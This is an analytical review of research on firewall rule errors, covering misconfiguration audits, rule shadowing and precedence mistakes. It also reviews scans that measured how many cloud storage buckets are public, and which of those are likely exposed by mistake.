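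The correlation also can't separate misunderstood precedence from the other causes. Mistakes about which of two rules takes precedence might well become more common as lists grow, because a list of 79 rules contains 3,081 pairs and a list twice as long contains more than four times as many. But broad rules written by someone who understands the list perfectly and has no time to find out which ports a supplier needs might also become more common.

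### Sorting the 12 errors by cause

The table sorts the 12 errors in the 2004 audit by the cause that seems most likely from each error's definition, with the most common errors first. Only the administrators could confirm these causes, and Wool did not interview them.

| Error | Most likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound rule with "Any" as destination | Scope error | The author means the internet, but "Any" also covers the DMZ |
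| Zone-spanning object | Scope error | The author assumes that all the addresses are on one side of the firewall |
| "Any" service allowed in | Over-grant | Opening everything is quicker than finding out what is needed |
| Insecure protocols for access to the firewall | Over-grant | The administrator finds telnet convenient |
| Management from outside the network | Over-grant | The administrator wants to work from home |
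| Network diagnostic messages (ICMP) allowed everywhere | Unsafe default | Older versions came with the setting on |
| Unix remote procedure calls allowed | Over-grant or scope error | The author wants the service, or forgets that a broad rule includes it |
| More than five machines can manage the firewall | Over-grant | The author adds machines for convenience |
| Windows file sharing allowed | Over-grant or scope error | The author wants the service, or forgets that a broad rule includes it |
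| Name lookups over UDP allowed everywhere | Unsafe default | Older versions came with the setting on |
| No "stealth" rule to block traffic addressed to the firewall itself | Closest to an unsafe default | Nobody wrote the rule |
| Name lookups over TCP allowed everywhere | Unsafe default | Older versions came with the setting on |

None of Wool's definitions of the 12 errors mentions a rule's position in the list. Each error is a certain kind of rule, object or setting, or in one case a missing rule. The definitions of the 36 errors in the 2010 audit do not mention position either. They all describe traffic that the firewall allows or a rule that allows it.

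Of the errors Wool defines, a missing stealth rule comes closest to a precedence error. The stealth rule drops all traffic addressed to the firewall itself. If the firewall applies the first rule that matches, the stealth rule works only when it comes before any broader rule that accepts the same traffic. Putting it too low is a precedence error, but Wool's definition covers only the absence of the rule.

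Wool acknowledges that an outbound rule with "Any" as its destination is safe if the administrator carefully adds other rules that restrict the unwanted access. Under first-match, those rules have no effect unless they come before the "Any" rule. Wool counts the same error against the firewall whether the administrator puts them before that rule or at the bottom.

In another example, the 2010 list counts an error when outsiders can reach more than 2,000 TCP ports. Wool explains that this usually happens because an administrator has permitted all TCP ports and placed a few rules above that one to block particular ports. These administrators understand rule precedence, but they permit too much and then try to block the most dangerous ports.

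Some of the errors Wool counted may be precedence errors. Suppose an administrator writes a rule to block Windows file sharing but places it below a rule that accepts all traffic from a supplier. An audit would record that the firewall allows Windows file sharing, just as it would if the administrator had allowed it on purpose. Wool has no category for ordering mistakes, but that does not show they were rare. His figures are consistent with such mistakes causing almost none of the access he found, or a good part of it.

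### Paying customers and an interested author

The organisations in both audits had chosen to take part. Those in the 2004 audit had paid an outside company to check their rules, and those in the 2010 audit used AlgoSec Firewall Analyzer, which Wool had helped to develop. Wool warns that this could have biased the samples towards badly configured firewalls. The technical report adds that some customers apparently bought the software because they felt their rule sets had become too complex to manage.

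Even random samples this small would give imprecise results. A figure of 60% from 84 firewalls has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and a figure of 80% from 37 firewalls has a margin of about 13. These margins don't account for the customers having selected themselves, which could cause a larger error.

Wool also had a commercial interest in finding that most firewalls are badly configured, because he was a co-founder and the chief technical officer of AlgoSec, which sells audit software. He discloses this role in both articles. The interest need not have affected the counting, which followed fixed definitions, but it could have influenced which settings he called errors and where he set the thresholds. Readers can judge the definitions but cannot check the counts, because the companies supplied their rule sets under non-disclosure agreements.

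Wool has answered several of these objections, including the complaint that the sample is small and biased. He replies that researchers almost never obtain real rule sets, so any figures are valuable, and that colleagues in the security industry have had the same experience. He also points to Blaster and Sapphire, two worms that spread across the internet in 2003, which a well-configured firewall could easily have blocked. Their spread is good evidence that many firewalls were too open, but it doesn't show what share were, and a worm can also enter on a laptop that someone carries into the office. The colleagues' experience may be biased in the same way as the sample, since security consultants mostly see companies that have asked for help.

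When a participant in the 2006 discussion suggested that Check Point's customers were not representative, Wool replied that the product protected banks, schools, governments and telecommunications companies, and so covered much of what mattered. He added that the same kinds of people in the same organisations would run any other firewall. The 2010 audit partly supports him. Only five Cisco firewalls had an FC of 1,000 or more, but they had about as many errors as the worst Check Point firewalls. Below that level, Cisco firewalls had clearly fewer errors than Check Point firewalls of similar complexity.

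He doesn't know what the companies intended, so he argues that their firewalls may be worse than his figures show, because an auditor who knew each network might find faults that the guidelines don't cover. That is probably right about some faults, such as a rule that opens a payroll server to the wrong supplier. But access that breaks the guidelines can also be safe and intended, as with the restricted outbound rule, so his figures aren't a strict minimum.

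### Evidence since 2005

Wool's audits appear to be the most recent studies that count errors in corporate firewall rule sets and state their sample, and comparable studies from 2020 to 2026 are hard to find. Newer internet scans show only which machines respond, and recent studies of rule files cover other systems or address other questions. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025), for instance, examined 237 access lists from a cloud network but counted overlapping rules, which are not necessarily errors.

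*Inside Job* (2025) counted errors in the network settings of applications packaged for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across groups of machines. Every application in two of its collections had at least one misconfiguration, with averages of 3.35 and 4.44 per application. Of the applications that organisations had packaged for internal use, 39% had at least one. As in Wool's audits, an error meant a departure from a security standard. But the applications' packagers wrote these settings, so the results are weak evidence of how often administrators make errors in firewall rules for their own networks.

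In a survey reported by BizTech, 49% of firewall administrators thought their rule sets were likely to contain undetected errors. BizTech doesn't name the survey. It may be the University of Notre Dame survey described in Chapple, D'Arcy and Striegel's *An Analysis of Firewall Rulebase (Mis)Management Practices* (2009), but a published summary of that article does not include the figure. The Notre Dame survey had 148 respondents, of whom 101 gave valid answers. For *Firewall Administration Survey* (2007), Chapple recruited participants through an open mailing list and asked them to forward the invitation, so they were self-selected.

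If the 49% figure is sound, it is consistent with the 2004 audit, in which every firewall had an error. An auditor would count a rule that opens every port to a supplier as an error, but an administrator who opened the ports on purpose knows about the rule and would not call it an undetected error.

Companies that sell firewall software have commissioned most of the other surveys. In 2009 the firewall-management company Secure Passage polled 253 executives at large American companies, and 73% thought their firewall rules were too complex or out of control, according to its *Survey Finds Complex Firewall Policies and Lack of Automated Management Tools* (2009). Two years later Tufin, another such company, surveyed 100 network administrators. Network Computing's *Half Of Firewall Rules Configured Improperly, Survey Says* (2011) reported that 85% of them said half of their rule changes later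 needed fixing. Vigilance Security Magazine's *survey reveals change management leads to security breach* gives the figure as "up to 50%", which would also fit an administrator who had to fix one change in a hundred.

The most recent survey with a stated sample is Dark Reading's *The State of Firewall Security* (2024), which Tufin also commissioned. In September 2024, 105 managers at companies with at least 20 firewalls answered it online. When asked about the challenges of managing firewall policies, 42% chose errors and misconfiguration, and 47% chose redundant, outdated or "shadowed" rules. A shadowed rule never takes effect because an earlier rule always applies first. Respondents could choose at most three challenges, so some may have left out errors because they had three worse problems.

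Changes to firewall settings interrupted applications more than ten times a year at about a third of the organisations. These errors block legitimate traffic, and Wool's audits could not have counted them because both of his lists cover only errors that let too much traffic in.

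## Overlapping rules and mistakes about which rule wins

Wool's lists of errors cover single rules and the traffic they let in. Other researchers have compared the rules within a rule set, and most have counted overlaps. Since the order of firewall rules matters only where they conflict, these counts measure the opportunities for ordering mistakes rather than the number of mistakes made.

### Shadowed rules and deliberate exceptions

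A shadowed rule never decides anything, because earlier rules catch every packet that it fits. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, use the word only if the earlier rule makes the opposite decision. They sort overlapping pairs as follows (the examples are new):

| Name | How the two rules relate | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
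| Shadowing | The earlier rule fits everything the later one fits and decides the other way | Accept everything from a supplier, then deny one of its laptops | Error |
| Generalisation | The later rule fits everything the earlier one fits, and more, and decides the other way | Deny one laptop, then accept the rest of the supplier's network | Warning |
| Correlation | Each rule fits some packets that the other doesn't, and they disagree about the packets they share | Accept everything from the supplier, then deny remote desktop connections from anywhere | Warning |
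| Redundancy | Removing one of the rules would change nothing | Accept the supplier on every port, then accept the supplier on port 443 | Error, because extra rules slow the firewall |

Several rules can also shadow another one together. Yuan, Mai and colleagues, in *FIREMAN* (2006), describe a rule that accepts traffic from a block of 256 addresses. One earlier rule denies the lower half of the block and another denies the upper half. Neither rule alone shadows the accept rule, so a program that compares only two rules at a time would miss the problem.

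Generalisation gets only a warning because administrators use it to make exceptions. But the same lines can also result from a precedence error. Suppose a firewall contains these rules:

1. Accept connections from 203.0.113.20, a supplier's technician, to the payroll server.
2. Deny all connections from the supplier's network to the payroll server.

The same two rules can be deliberate or a mistake. An administrator may have written them together to keep out everyone at the supplier except the technician. Or an administrator may have inherited rule 1 and added rule 2 years later, after thieves broke into the supplier's network, believing that a deny rule always wins. In that case, the thieves can still reach the payroll server if they control the technician's machine.

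A comment in the file can sometimes show whether an overlap is deliberate. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2016) shows a typical rule list for the routers that connect Microsoft's Azure cloud to the internet. One section permits all traffic to a block of addresses. A later section denies traffic to port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing, at every address. A comment labels the first section as permits for addresses without port blocks, so the exemption is clearly deliberate. Without the comment, a reader might think that the administrator had meant the port ban to cover every address and had put it too low in the list.

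Even a fully shadowed rule may be intentional. Al-Shaer and colleagues accept that an administrator with several firewalls may temporarily block some traffic on one and leave the rules that allow it in place on another. Someone could do the same within a single list by putting a temporary ban at the top.

### A broad allow above a narrow deny

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the classic ordering error with a worm called MyDoom.A, which opened a back door on TCP port 3127 of the computers it infected. An administrator wants to let staff connect to the internet but block that port for one part of the network:

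| Position | Source | Destination | Service | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all internal machines, 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.255.255 | any | TCP, any port | accept |
| 2 | one office, 192.168.1.0 to 192.168.1.255 | any | TCP port 3127 | deny |

An infected machine at 192.168.1.50 sends a packet to port 3127 of an outside computer. The packet fits both rules, and under first-match the firewall accepts it at rule 1. In the notation used earlier, the list comes to

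accepted = m1

and rule 2 has vanished from the expression. With the two rules swapped, it comes to

accepted = (not m2) and m1

and the firewall drops the packet.

The same two lines would work in some other systems. Under deny-overrides, rule 2 blocks the port wherever it appears in the list. According to Yuan and colleagues, the packet filter in BSD operating systems applies the last matching rule, so the original order is correct there too. Jayaraman and colleagues report that Azure uses first-match on its routers and deny-overrides in the packet filters on the servers that run customers' virtual machines. An operator who moves between such systems can wrongly assume that one resolves conflicts between rules the way another does.

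### A narrow allow meant as a limit

A company publishes its website from an S3 bucket, so it has lifted the block on public access. Later it stores internal reports in the same bucket. The policy then has two statements:

1. Allow everyone to read every file in the bucket.
2. Allow the company's own AWS account to read files in the reports folder.

The author of the second statement expects it to take over for the reports folder, since it is more specific. It doesn't. When a stranger asks for reports/q3.pdf, statement 1 allows the request and no statement denies it, so S3 hands over the file. Because everyone who fits statement 2 also fits statement 1,

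accepted = a1 or a2 = a1

and the second statement has no effect. The formula that Jayaraman and colleagues give for deny-overrides, which is the same as S3's, shows that this is true of any such attempt. Another allow can make a request easier to grant but never harder, so no allow statement can restrict anything. The author has to narrow statement 1 to the website's files, or add a statement that denies the reports folder to everyone outside the company's account.

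The most specific rule does win in routing tables, the lists a router uses to choose where to send a packet next. Bjørner and Jayaraman (2016), in *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure*, explain that a general entry applies only if no entry with a more specific address range matches. A network engineer who writes bucket policies may well expect them to work the same way.

A count of conflicts would miss this error because both statements allow access and so do not conflict. Firewall administrators can make the same mistake. An administrator who has let a supplier in on every port may later add a rule that accepts the supplier on port 443, and think that the supplier is now limited to that port. Under the classification above, the new rule is only redundant, and a colleague might delete it without asking what it was for.

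### How common overlaps are

The largest recent counts are in *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*. Its researchers examined router ACLs from a large cloud provider's network and from a university campus with 1,421 device configurations:

| Sample | ACLs examined | At least one | More than 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, overlaps | 237 | 69 (29%) | 48 (20%) |
| Campus, conflicts | 11,088 | about 4,180 (37.7%) | about 1,130 (10%) |
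| Campus, conflicts in which neither rule lies wholly inside the other | 11,088 | about 2,060 (18.6%) | about 340 (3%) |

In the cloud network, most lists had no overlaps, and most of the others had many. One list, which filters traffic from an outside network, had more than 100 pairs of overlapping rules.

Many administrators end a list with a rule that denies everything, which conflicts with every accept rule above it. A list of 21 accept rules and a closing ban therefore has 21 conflicts, although its order is ordinary. The 37.7% in the first of the two campus rows includes many harmless conflicts like these. The researchers excluded them from the 18.6% in the other row by leaving out every pair in which one rule lies wholly inside the other. But that also excludes the plainest kind of ordering error, as in the worm example, where the deny for port 3127 lies wholly inside the accept rule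 above it.

Between none and 38% of the campus lists could contain an ordering error. The other 62% have no conflicts, so rearranging their rules would change nothing. The share with errors can't be narrowed further because the researchers did not ask the owners which result they had wanted. They were studying how often the right place for a new rule is unclear.

Counting pairs can also overstate the number of conflicts that affect traffic. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li et al., 2025) describes a list whose first rule denies all traffic from one data centre to another, and whose second permits web traffic from anywhere to the second data centre. If an operator adds a rule that denies everything from the first data centre, it seems to conflict with the second rule, because both match web traffic between the two centres. But the first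 rule already blocks that traffic. A conflict also has no effect if the packets never pass through the router that holds the list. In tests, ignoring these two cases made conflict detection about 70% less accurate.

The paper does not mention removing duplicates from the campus sample, so the campus counts may include many copies of the same ACL. If the university had put one ACL on hundreds of switches, a single administrator's decision would be counted hundreds of times. The cloud sample contained no identical ACLs, although some may have come from the same template.

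### Earlier counts

Yuan and colleagues ran their program on three firewalls, which had 249, 94 and 36 rules. It reported no shadowed rules and 16 conflicts, all in one list of 141 rules on the largest firewall. The list let outsiders send any diagnostic message to four machines, denied two kinds of message to the networks around those machines, and accepted all other diagnostic messages. Yuan and colleagues thought the list probably contained no mistakes. They do not report asking the firewall's administrator about the conflicts, though the administrator confirmed that two other rules on the same firewall were redundant.

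In *Fast, Cheap, and In Control*, Bhatt, Okita and Rao (2008) of Hewlett-Packard examined more firewalls in less depth, analysing more than 50 configurations collected from 34 Check Point firewalls over more than two years. Longer rule lists had more rules that interfered with one another, and more of those rules took opposite actions. When administrators cleaned up one rule set before moving it to a new firewall, the number of partly ineffective rules fell at first and then began to rise again. Bhatt and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether any list enforced the right policy, so the additional conflicts could all be sensible exceptions.

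Bhatt and colleagues did know the intended result in one case, where a company was replacing an old firewall. Support staff copied about 350 rules by hand into the new one, which was supposed to behave identically. Comparing the two, the researchers found rules that were missing, out of order or set to the wrong action. The staff had the correct order in front of them, so the ordering errors were probably slips rather than misunderstandings of precedence.

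Al-Shaer and Hamed's team gave 12 administrators a written policy to turn into firewall rules. The lists for a single firewall had 40 rules on average. The team's program flagged anomalies equal to about 8% of the rules written by experts, 13% of those by administrators of intermediate skill and 27% of those by beginners. For a network of three firewalls, the figures were 18%, 26% and 39%.

Al-Shaer and colleagues treat these percentages as a measure of error, but the percentages include redundant rules, which were common at every skill level and don't change who gets in. They may also include exceptions that the exercise called for. The team could have checked every list against the written policy, but the program compared the rules only with one another. Each percentage also rests on only a few people, since the 12 participants were spread across three skill levels. The team also ran the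 program on real firewalls at its university and at local companies. It found many anomalies that people checking by eye had missed, but the article doesn't say how many.

### Ordering errors checked against what the owner wanted

Diekmann, Schwaighofer and Carle (2016), in *Certifying Spoofing-Protection of Firewalls*, document a rule-ordering error that let the wrong packets through a working firewall. Their program checks whether a firewall that uses iptables, the standard Linux filter, stops machines from sending packets with a false source address. They describe in detail only the largest and most interesting rule set they tested, which had about 4,800 rules for a firewall connecting about 20 internal networks.

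For each internal network, the firewall had three groups of rules. One checked that nobody was using an address registered to another machine, one checked that the source address belonged to that network, and one accepted traffic for approved services. But a packet could reach the third group for one network before it reached the address checks for the network it came from, so a machine could send a packet with a false source address and have it accepted under another network's rules. The researchers confirmed this by sending such packets through the live firewall. They fixed the error by moving all the address checks above the rules that accept traffic.

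The original order was wrong, because the purpose of the address checks was clear and the repaired rule set went into use. The paper does not report what the administrator believed. The administrator may have known that the first matching rule decides and still failed to notice, among 4,800 rules, that a packet from one network could match a rule written for another. Or the administrator may have thought that each group of rules applied only to its own network's packets, in which case the cause was a scope error.

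The program's other warnings about the same firewall had different causes. One came from a temporary workaround that someone forgot to remove. Another concerned rules that limited how many SSH connections a machine could open. The checks for false addresses did not cover those rules, so an outsider could pose as internal machines, use up their allowance and stop them from opening new connections. The last concerned a test network that was deliberately left unprotected. An auditor who did not ask about it would have counted it as an error.

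Microsoft also compares rules with what their owner wants, but its published results cover Azure's own routers and firewalls, not the rules that customers write. Azure's engineers write requirements, called contracts, such as that customers' machines must not be able to reach the SSH ports of management devices. A program called SecGuru checks the rules against the contracts once a day and whenever a router changes. Bjørner and Jayaraman report more than 40,000 checks a month and about one alert a day, or fewer than one per thousand checks. That rate is not the share of rule lists that contain an error, because most of the checks repeat earlier ones. Each alert typically identified three to five faulty blocks of 4,096 addresses. Many alerts may have come from outdated or mistyped ranges, since they identify faulty addresses and Azure's addresses change often, but the paper does not sort them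 by cause.

### Why errors that let people in survive

When a firewall blocks traffic that people need, they complain and someone fixes it. Nobody has a reason to report unwanted traffic getting in, because everyone who needs access still has it. Ding and colleagues spoke to a university network operator who deals with rule conflicts only after users report them. They explain that finding conflicts in advance by hand is impractical because there are too many combinations of rules to check. An operator who relies on user reports will find conflicts that block needed traffic but almost none that let in unwanted traffic.

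Bhatt and colleagues add that staff sometimes notice extra access but don't report it because they find it useful. Bjørner and Jayaraman warn that a misconfiguration may go unnoticed until someone attacks the network or a correctly configured device fails and traffic shifts to a misconfigured one. The public write access at Twilio lasted more than four years, until an attacker used it.

This selection effect can be large even if administrators err equally often in both directions. Suppose they make one error a month that blocks wanted traffic and one that admits unwanted traffic. They fix the blocking error after three days, or a tenth of a month, and overlook the opening for two years. The average number of errors present at any time is the rate at which people make them multiplied by how long they last:

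blocking errors: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1

openings: 1 × 24 = 24

An auditor checking on a random day would find 240 times as many openings as blocking errors. The company's help desk would have recorded 24 blocking errors over the two years and perhaps no openings. Neither count would accurately show how often administrators make each kind of mistake. Bjørner and Jayaraman call misconfigurations such as faulty ACLs a dominant source of network outages, but outages are also the symptom people are most likely to report.

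Precedence errors can block too much or allow too much, and users usually report only the first kind. In S3, an author who adds an allow statement to make an exception to a ban soon hears from the person who still can't get in. An author who adds a narrow allow to limit a broad one hears nothing, because the broad one still applies and nobody loses access. Authors therefore learn from experience that an allow doesn't override a deny, but not that a narrow allow doesn't limit a broad one. With firewalls, Ding and colleagues describe it as common practice to insert new rules at the top of a list, where they override every older rule they conflict with. If the new rule is a deny that covers too much, users will notice within hours. If it is an accept rule for a whole supplier, it overrides the older ban on the supplier's stolen laptop, and the thief gains access without causing a problem that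 users would report.

Asking authors as they write a rule would catch both kinds. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* presents a prototype, Clarify, that does this. A language model turns an English request into a single rule, and a separate program works out where in the list the rule's position would matter. The program then shows the author an example whose outcome depends on which of two positions the rule takes, and asks which outcome is right. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining positions. A new rule that overlaps with seven existing ones has eight possible positions among them, so three questions are enough. With 100 overlapping rules, seven questions would be enough.

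So far the prototype handles only rules about which routes a network accepts or announces, and it can place a new rule only at the top or bottom of a list. The researchers tried it on a small invented network, where building the rules for three routers took 17 such questions. They have not yet tested it with network operators.

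## How many storage buckets are public, and how many by mistake

Researchers can count open storage buckets without the owners' help, because anyone who knows a bucket's name can open its web address. Amazon S3 returns the bucket's file list if that list is public, an "Access Denied" message if it isn't, and a different error if no bucket has that name. But Amazon publishes no directory of names, so each study covers only the buckets whose names the researchers guessed or found.

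These studies count a bucket as public if anyone can list its files, even if strangers can't open them. A scan that checks only for this misses individual files that an owner has made public. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Data on the Danger of Publicly Exposed S3 Buckets* describes such files as one of the two main routes to exposure.

### Three scans

In March 2013 Rapid7, which sells security testing and software for finding weaknesses in networks, reported that 1,951 of the 12,328 Amazon S3 buckets it had found were public, or about one in six. Its researcher Will Vandevanter describes the method in Help Net Security's *Thousands of Amazon S3 buckets left open exposing private data*. He looked for buckets named after the 1,000 largest American companies, with endings such as "-backup", and after the 100,000 most visited websites. He added bucket addresses from a search engine and from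 an existing crawl of the web, which supplied most of the names.

Continella and colleagues scanned S3 between February and June 2018 and found 240,461 buckets. They guessed the names of 132,686, nearly all of them single dictionary words, with or without small changes such as a missing letter. Another 105,307 came from passive DNS records, logs that some companies keep of the internet addresses people look up. The last 2,468 came from websites that load pictures or code from S3. The researchers checked, without downloading the contents, whether a stranger could open a random sample of up to 30 files in each public bucket. To test whether strangers could add files, they tried to upload a short note that warned the owner.

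The paper's results table gives 34,145 public buckets (14.2%), 27,492 with files that strangers could open (11.4%) and 6,599 to which strangers could add files (2.7%). The introduction gives 11.01%, 8.46% and 2.29% for the same categories, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The counts in the table are the better guide because the percentages in the conclusion agree with them.

The third scan, *Stratosphere*, covered Google's and Alibaba's storage services as well as Amazon's. Its researchers gathered bucket names from passive DNS records, the Bing search engine, public program code and GrayhatWarfare, a search engine for open buckets. Using methods adapted from password cracking, a program learned common patterns from these names, such as a random string followed by "test", and generated new names to try. The paper reports 2.1 million buckets, of which 173,000 were public.

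| Scan | Buckets found | Public | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, 2013 | 12,328 | 1,951 | 16% |
| Continella and colleagues, 2018 | 240,461 | 34,145 | 14% |
| *Stratosphere*, 2019–2021 | 2.1 million | 173,000 | 8% |

The *Stratosphere* paper gives the public share as 13%, which doesn't match its own counts. The total may count some buckets more than once. The paper's figures for its 13 sources of names add up to about 2.1 million, but those sources overlap. Its five name-guessing programs contribute 1.01 million buckets to that sum, although together they found only 599,016 different ones. Without duplicates, the public share would be higher than 8% and could be as high as 13%.

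### How the choice of names affects the result

The fall from 16% to 8% does not show that owners became more careful, because each team found its buckets in a different way. The public share varies far more than that within the *Stratosphere* data alone, as the percentages calculated from its table of sources show:

| Source of names | Buckets found | Public | Public buckets with sensitive file names |
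|---|---|---|---|
| Passive DNS records (Farsight) | 773,595 | 12% | 3% |
| Passive DNS records (VirusTotal) | 91,414 | 19% | 14% |
| Bing | 16,998 | 25% | 26% |
| GrayhatWarfare | 42,074 | 89% | 5% |
| Rebuilt version of the 2018 guessing program | 125,712 | 13% | 1% |
| Random characters | 77,985 | 6% | 1% |
| Best of the new guessing programs | 286,610 | 5% | 2% |

GrayhatWarfare collects open buckets, so its 89% public share is expected. Bing lists pages that its crawler could read, which also favours public buckets. Passive DNS records favour buckets that people use. None of these sources is a random sample of all buckets, and the pooled average depends on how many bucket names came from each.

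Guessing is also more likely to find buckets with simple names. *Stratosphere* used a program designed to rate passwords to measure how hard each name is to guess. Public buckets that held sensitive files or had unsafe permissions were twice as likely as other public buckets to have a hard name. Suppose half of all public buckets have easy names and half have hard ones, and strangers can add files to 2% of those with easy names and 4% of those with hard names. The true rate is 3%, but a scan that finds only the easy names would give 2%.

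For this reason, *Stratosphere* says that earlier work undercounted buckets with unsafe permissions by a factor of 5.8 and those with sensitive files by a factor of 5.3. An undercount is plausible, but these factors are too large to apply to the results published in 2018.

Continella and colleagues did not publish all the settings of their guessing program, so *Stratosphere* had to rebuild it with its own. Over 99% of the names the rebuilt program found had only three or four characters. In the original study, trying every combination of three or four characters produced under 4% of the guessed buckets, and 44% of the whole sample came from passive DNS records. The original sample was therefore less skewed towards short names.

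The two teams also tested permissions differently. Continella and colleagues tried to upload a file and succeeded with 2.7% of all buckets. The *Stratosphere* team only read the buckets' ACLs, and only when these were public. With that method, the rebuilt program found unsafe permissions in 0.5% of its buckets. Part of the gap may reflect a real change over the two years between the tests, but the second test also missed any unsafe buckets whose ACLs were hidden.

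Some of the remaining difference comes from what each study counted as sensitive. Continella and colleagues looked for a few file types, such as database copies and password stores, and found them in at most 559 of the 27,492 buckets with readable files, or 2%. The *Stratosphere* team searched for 60 patterns and reported 10.6%, 5.3 times that share.

It is fairer to compare single programs under the same test. About 11% of the public buckets found by the best new program had unsafe permissions, compared with 4% of those found by the rebuilt program. Focusing on buckets with easy names therefore understated the problem, perhaps by a factor of three on this measure.

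### Amazon, Google and Alibaba

The *Stratosphere* team compared the three providers by reading the permission lists that buckets left visible:

| | Amazon | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public buckets with a visible list | 25,587 | 13,539 | 123 |
| …to which anyone can add files | 3,429 (13%) | 818 (6%) | 70 (57%) |
| …whose permissions anyone can change | 2,154 (8%) | 469 (3%) | 0 |
| Private buckets with a visible list | 11,753 | 114,817 | 92 |
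| …whose permissions anyone can change | 636 (5%) | 0 | 0 |

The percentages cover only buckets with visible access control lists (ACLs), which were about a quarter of Amazon's public buckets, a fifth of Google's and 0.5% of Alibaba's. Alibaba's 57% is based on 123 of about 25,000 buckets, so it is weak evidence about Alibaba's customers. Amazon's rates are probably higher than the rates for all its public buckets, because granting everyone full control of a bucket also makes its ACL visible. The sample therefore includes all of the most open buckets but leaves out many safer ones.

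The 636 private buckets in the last row are among the clearest errors in any of the scans, because strangers can't see the files but can change the permissions. Continella and colleagues point out that an attacker could open such a bucket, copy or replace its files and then restore the old permissions. A scan that only tries to list the files would count such a bucket as private.

The *Stratosphere* paper attributes Amazon's worse results to its complicated permissions, an explanation that fits the evidence poorly. Amazon offers over 100 permissions, Google 14, and Alibaba three settings for a whole bucket. But the researchers found these openings in ACLs, which offer only five permissions in S3. The long list of actions belongs to bucket policies and user policies, which the scan couldn't read. An S3 ACL also can't contain a deny, so none of these openings arose from a conflict between an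 allow and a deny in the same list. The owners may have misread whom a grant covered, expected a rule elsewhere to override it, or wanted to give everyone access.

The providers' customers also differ, and the study didn't adjust for that. Google, one of the three companies compared, paid for part of the research.

### Newer and older buckets

*Stratosphere* also grouped public buckets by when their owners created or last updated them. On Amazon, buckets from the latest year were 1.6 times as likely to have unsafe permissions as those from five years before, and four times as likely as those from ten years before. Google's rate stayed about level. Amazon's rate dipped in 2017 and 2018, when the company introduced Macie, which looks for sensitive data in buckets, and published several articles on S3 security. The rate rose again within a year and was higher still in 2020, although Amazon had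 launched its block on public access in late 2018.

These figures come from a single survey of buckets that were still public, so they can't show that owners made more mistakes each year. Owners of ten-year-old buckets had had ten years to notice an opening and close it, while owners of new ones had had months, so newer buckets would look worse even if owners made mistakes at a constant rate. The researchers suggest another reason newer buckets looked worse, that cloud storage had become easier for inexperienced people to use.

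### Signs that a bucket is public by mistake

In *1 in 6 Amazon Web Services Users Can't Read*, the security research company Securosis objected to Rapid7's scan on the grounds that S3 buckets are private by default and owners have to open them deliberately. The post's writer kept a public bucket for a training course. The post also misreported the result as one in six buckets holding sensitive data, when Rapid7 had found that one in six was public.

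A public bucket isn't always a mistake. But an owner can change a setting deliberately and be wrong about the effect, for example by granting access to "authenticated users" and thinking this means colleagues. To find out how many public buckets are mistakes, researchers have relied on three signs: sensitive files, permission for strangers to add or change files, and corrections by the owner.

#### Sensitive files

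*Stratosphere* gives the best-known estimate of this kind, 10.6% of public buckets, but that figure too conflicts with other numbers in the paper. The table of sources lists fewer than 10,000 buckets with sensitive file names, even though it counts buckets that appear under several sources more than once. That is under 6% of the 173,000 public buckets.

File names can also mislead because some public buckets are bait. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues, 2023) describes 112 S3 buckets set up for this purpose in February 2022. They had names such as "teslaproduction" and held a fake client list with invented social security numbers, a fake mail archive and a login key. Strangers could read them and add files. Any scan that relied on file names or write permission would have counted these buckets as serious mistakes. A few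 hundred such buckets would hardly change a rate based on 173,000, but nobody knows how many exist.

More often, researchers can't tell from a file's name whether it is private. Over half of the 5.3 billion files that Continella and colleagues counted were JPEG pictures, and no naming pattern distinguishes a shop's product photographs from private ones. Rapid7 had found personal photographs from a social media service among the public files it studied. Vandevanter, unlike the later researchers, opened some of the documents, and reports that many were marked "Confidential" or "Private". He doesn't say how many buckets they came from.

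El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025) applied a stricter test in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* by searching open buckets for passwords and access keys that still worked. They bought access to GrayhatWarfare's index of 453,296 open buckets and downloaded about 9 million files of ten types that often contain program settings. They then checked with the relevant services whether each password or key in the files still worked, and found 215 that did, in 192 files. Even if each of those files came from a different bucket, that is only 0.04% of the open buckets.

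The gap between 10.6% and 0.04% comes mostly from what each team counted. A backup copy of a customer database matches a file-name pattern but contains no working key, and it may do more harm than a key. El Yadmani and colleagues also left out every secret they couldn't test harmlessly. When they searched all the files in 400 randomly chosen buckets, they found one working secret that their main method had missed.

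A bucket may also be public on purpose but contain a sensitive file by mistake. For example, someone might upload a settings file with a password to a bucket meant for a public website.

#### Permission to add or change files

At least 2.7% of the buckets in the 2018 scan were probably misconfigured, because they let strangers add or replace files. Owners have many reasons to let the public read their files but few to let strangers change them. Continella and colleagues also found 191 websites that loaded parts of their pages from buckets that strangers could change. One belonged to a national newspaper in South America, whose front page showed two images that an attacker could have replaced.

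Using public write access as the sign of a mistake misses buckets that are wrongly open for reading only, which is how passports and customer records usually leak. It can also flag buckets that are open on purpose, such as bait or a folder where the public is supposed to leave files. A temporary opening that someone forgot to close, like the one at Twilio, would also count as a mistake.

#### Corrections by the owner

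Vandevanter used an archive of old web pages to find a few hundred private buckets that had once been public. Their owners had evidently changed their minds, but an owner may also make a bucket private because a project has ended. A fair test needs a comparison with owners who received no warning.

Strangers had left notes in 4,769 of the public buckets in the *Stratosphere* data, about 3%, to warn the owners that anyone could add files. In 46% of these buckets the owner kept uploading files afterwards, apparently without noticing. When the researchers rescanned public buckets a month later, those with a warning from 2020 were 1.3 times as likely to have become private or disappeared as public buckets last updated in 2020. Those with older warnings were less likely to have done so than buckets with no warning, by a factor of up to seven. Owners who respond to a warning do so early, and the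 buckets that remain public belong disproportionately to people who don't check them or don't mind that they are open.

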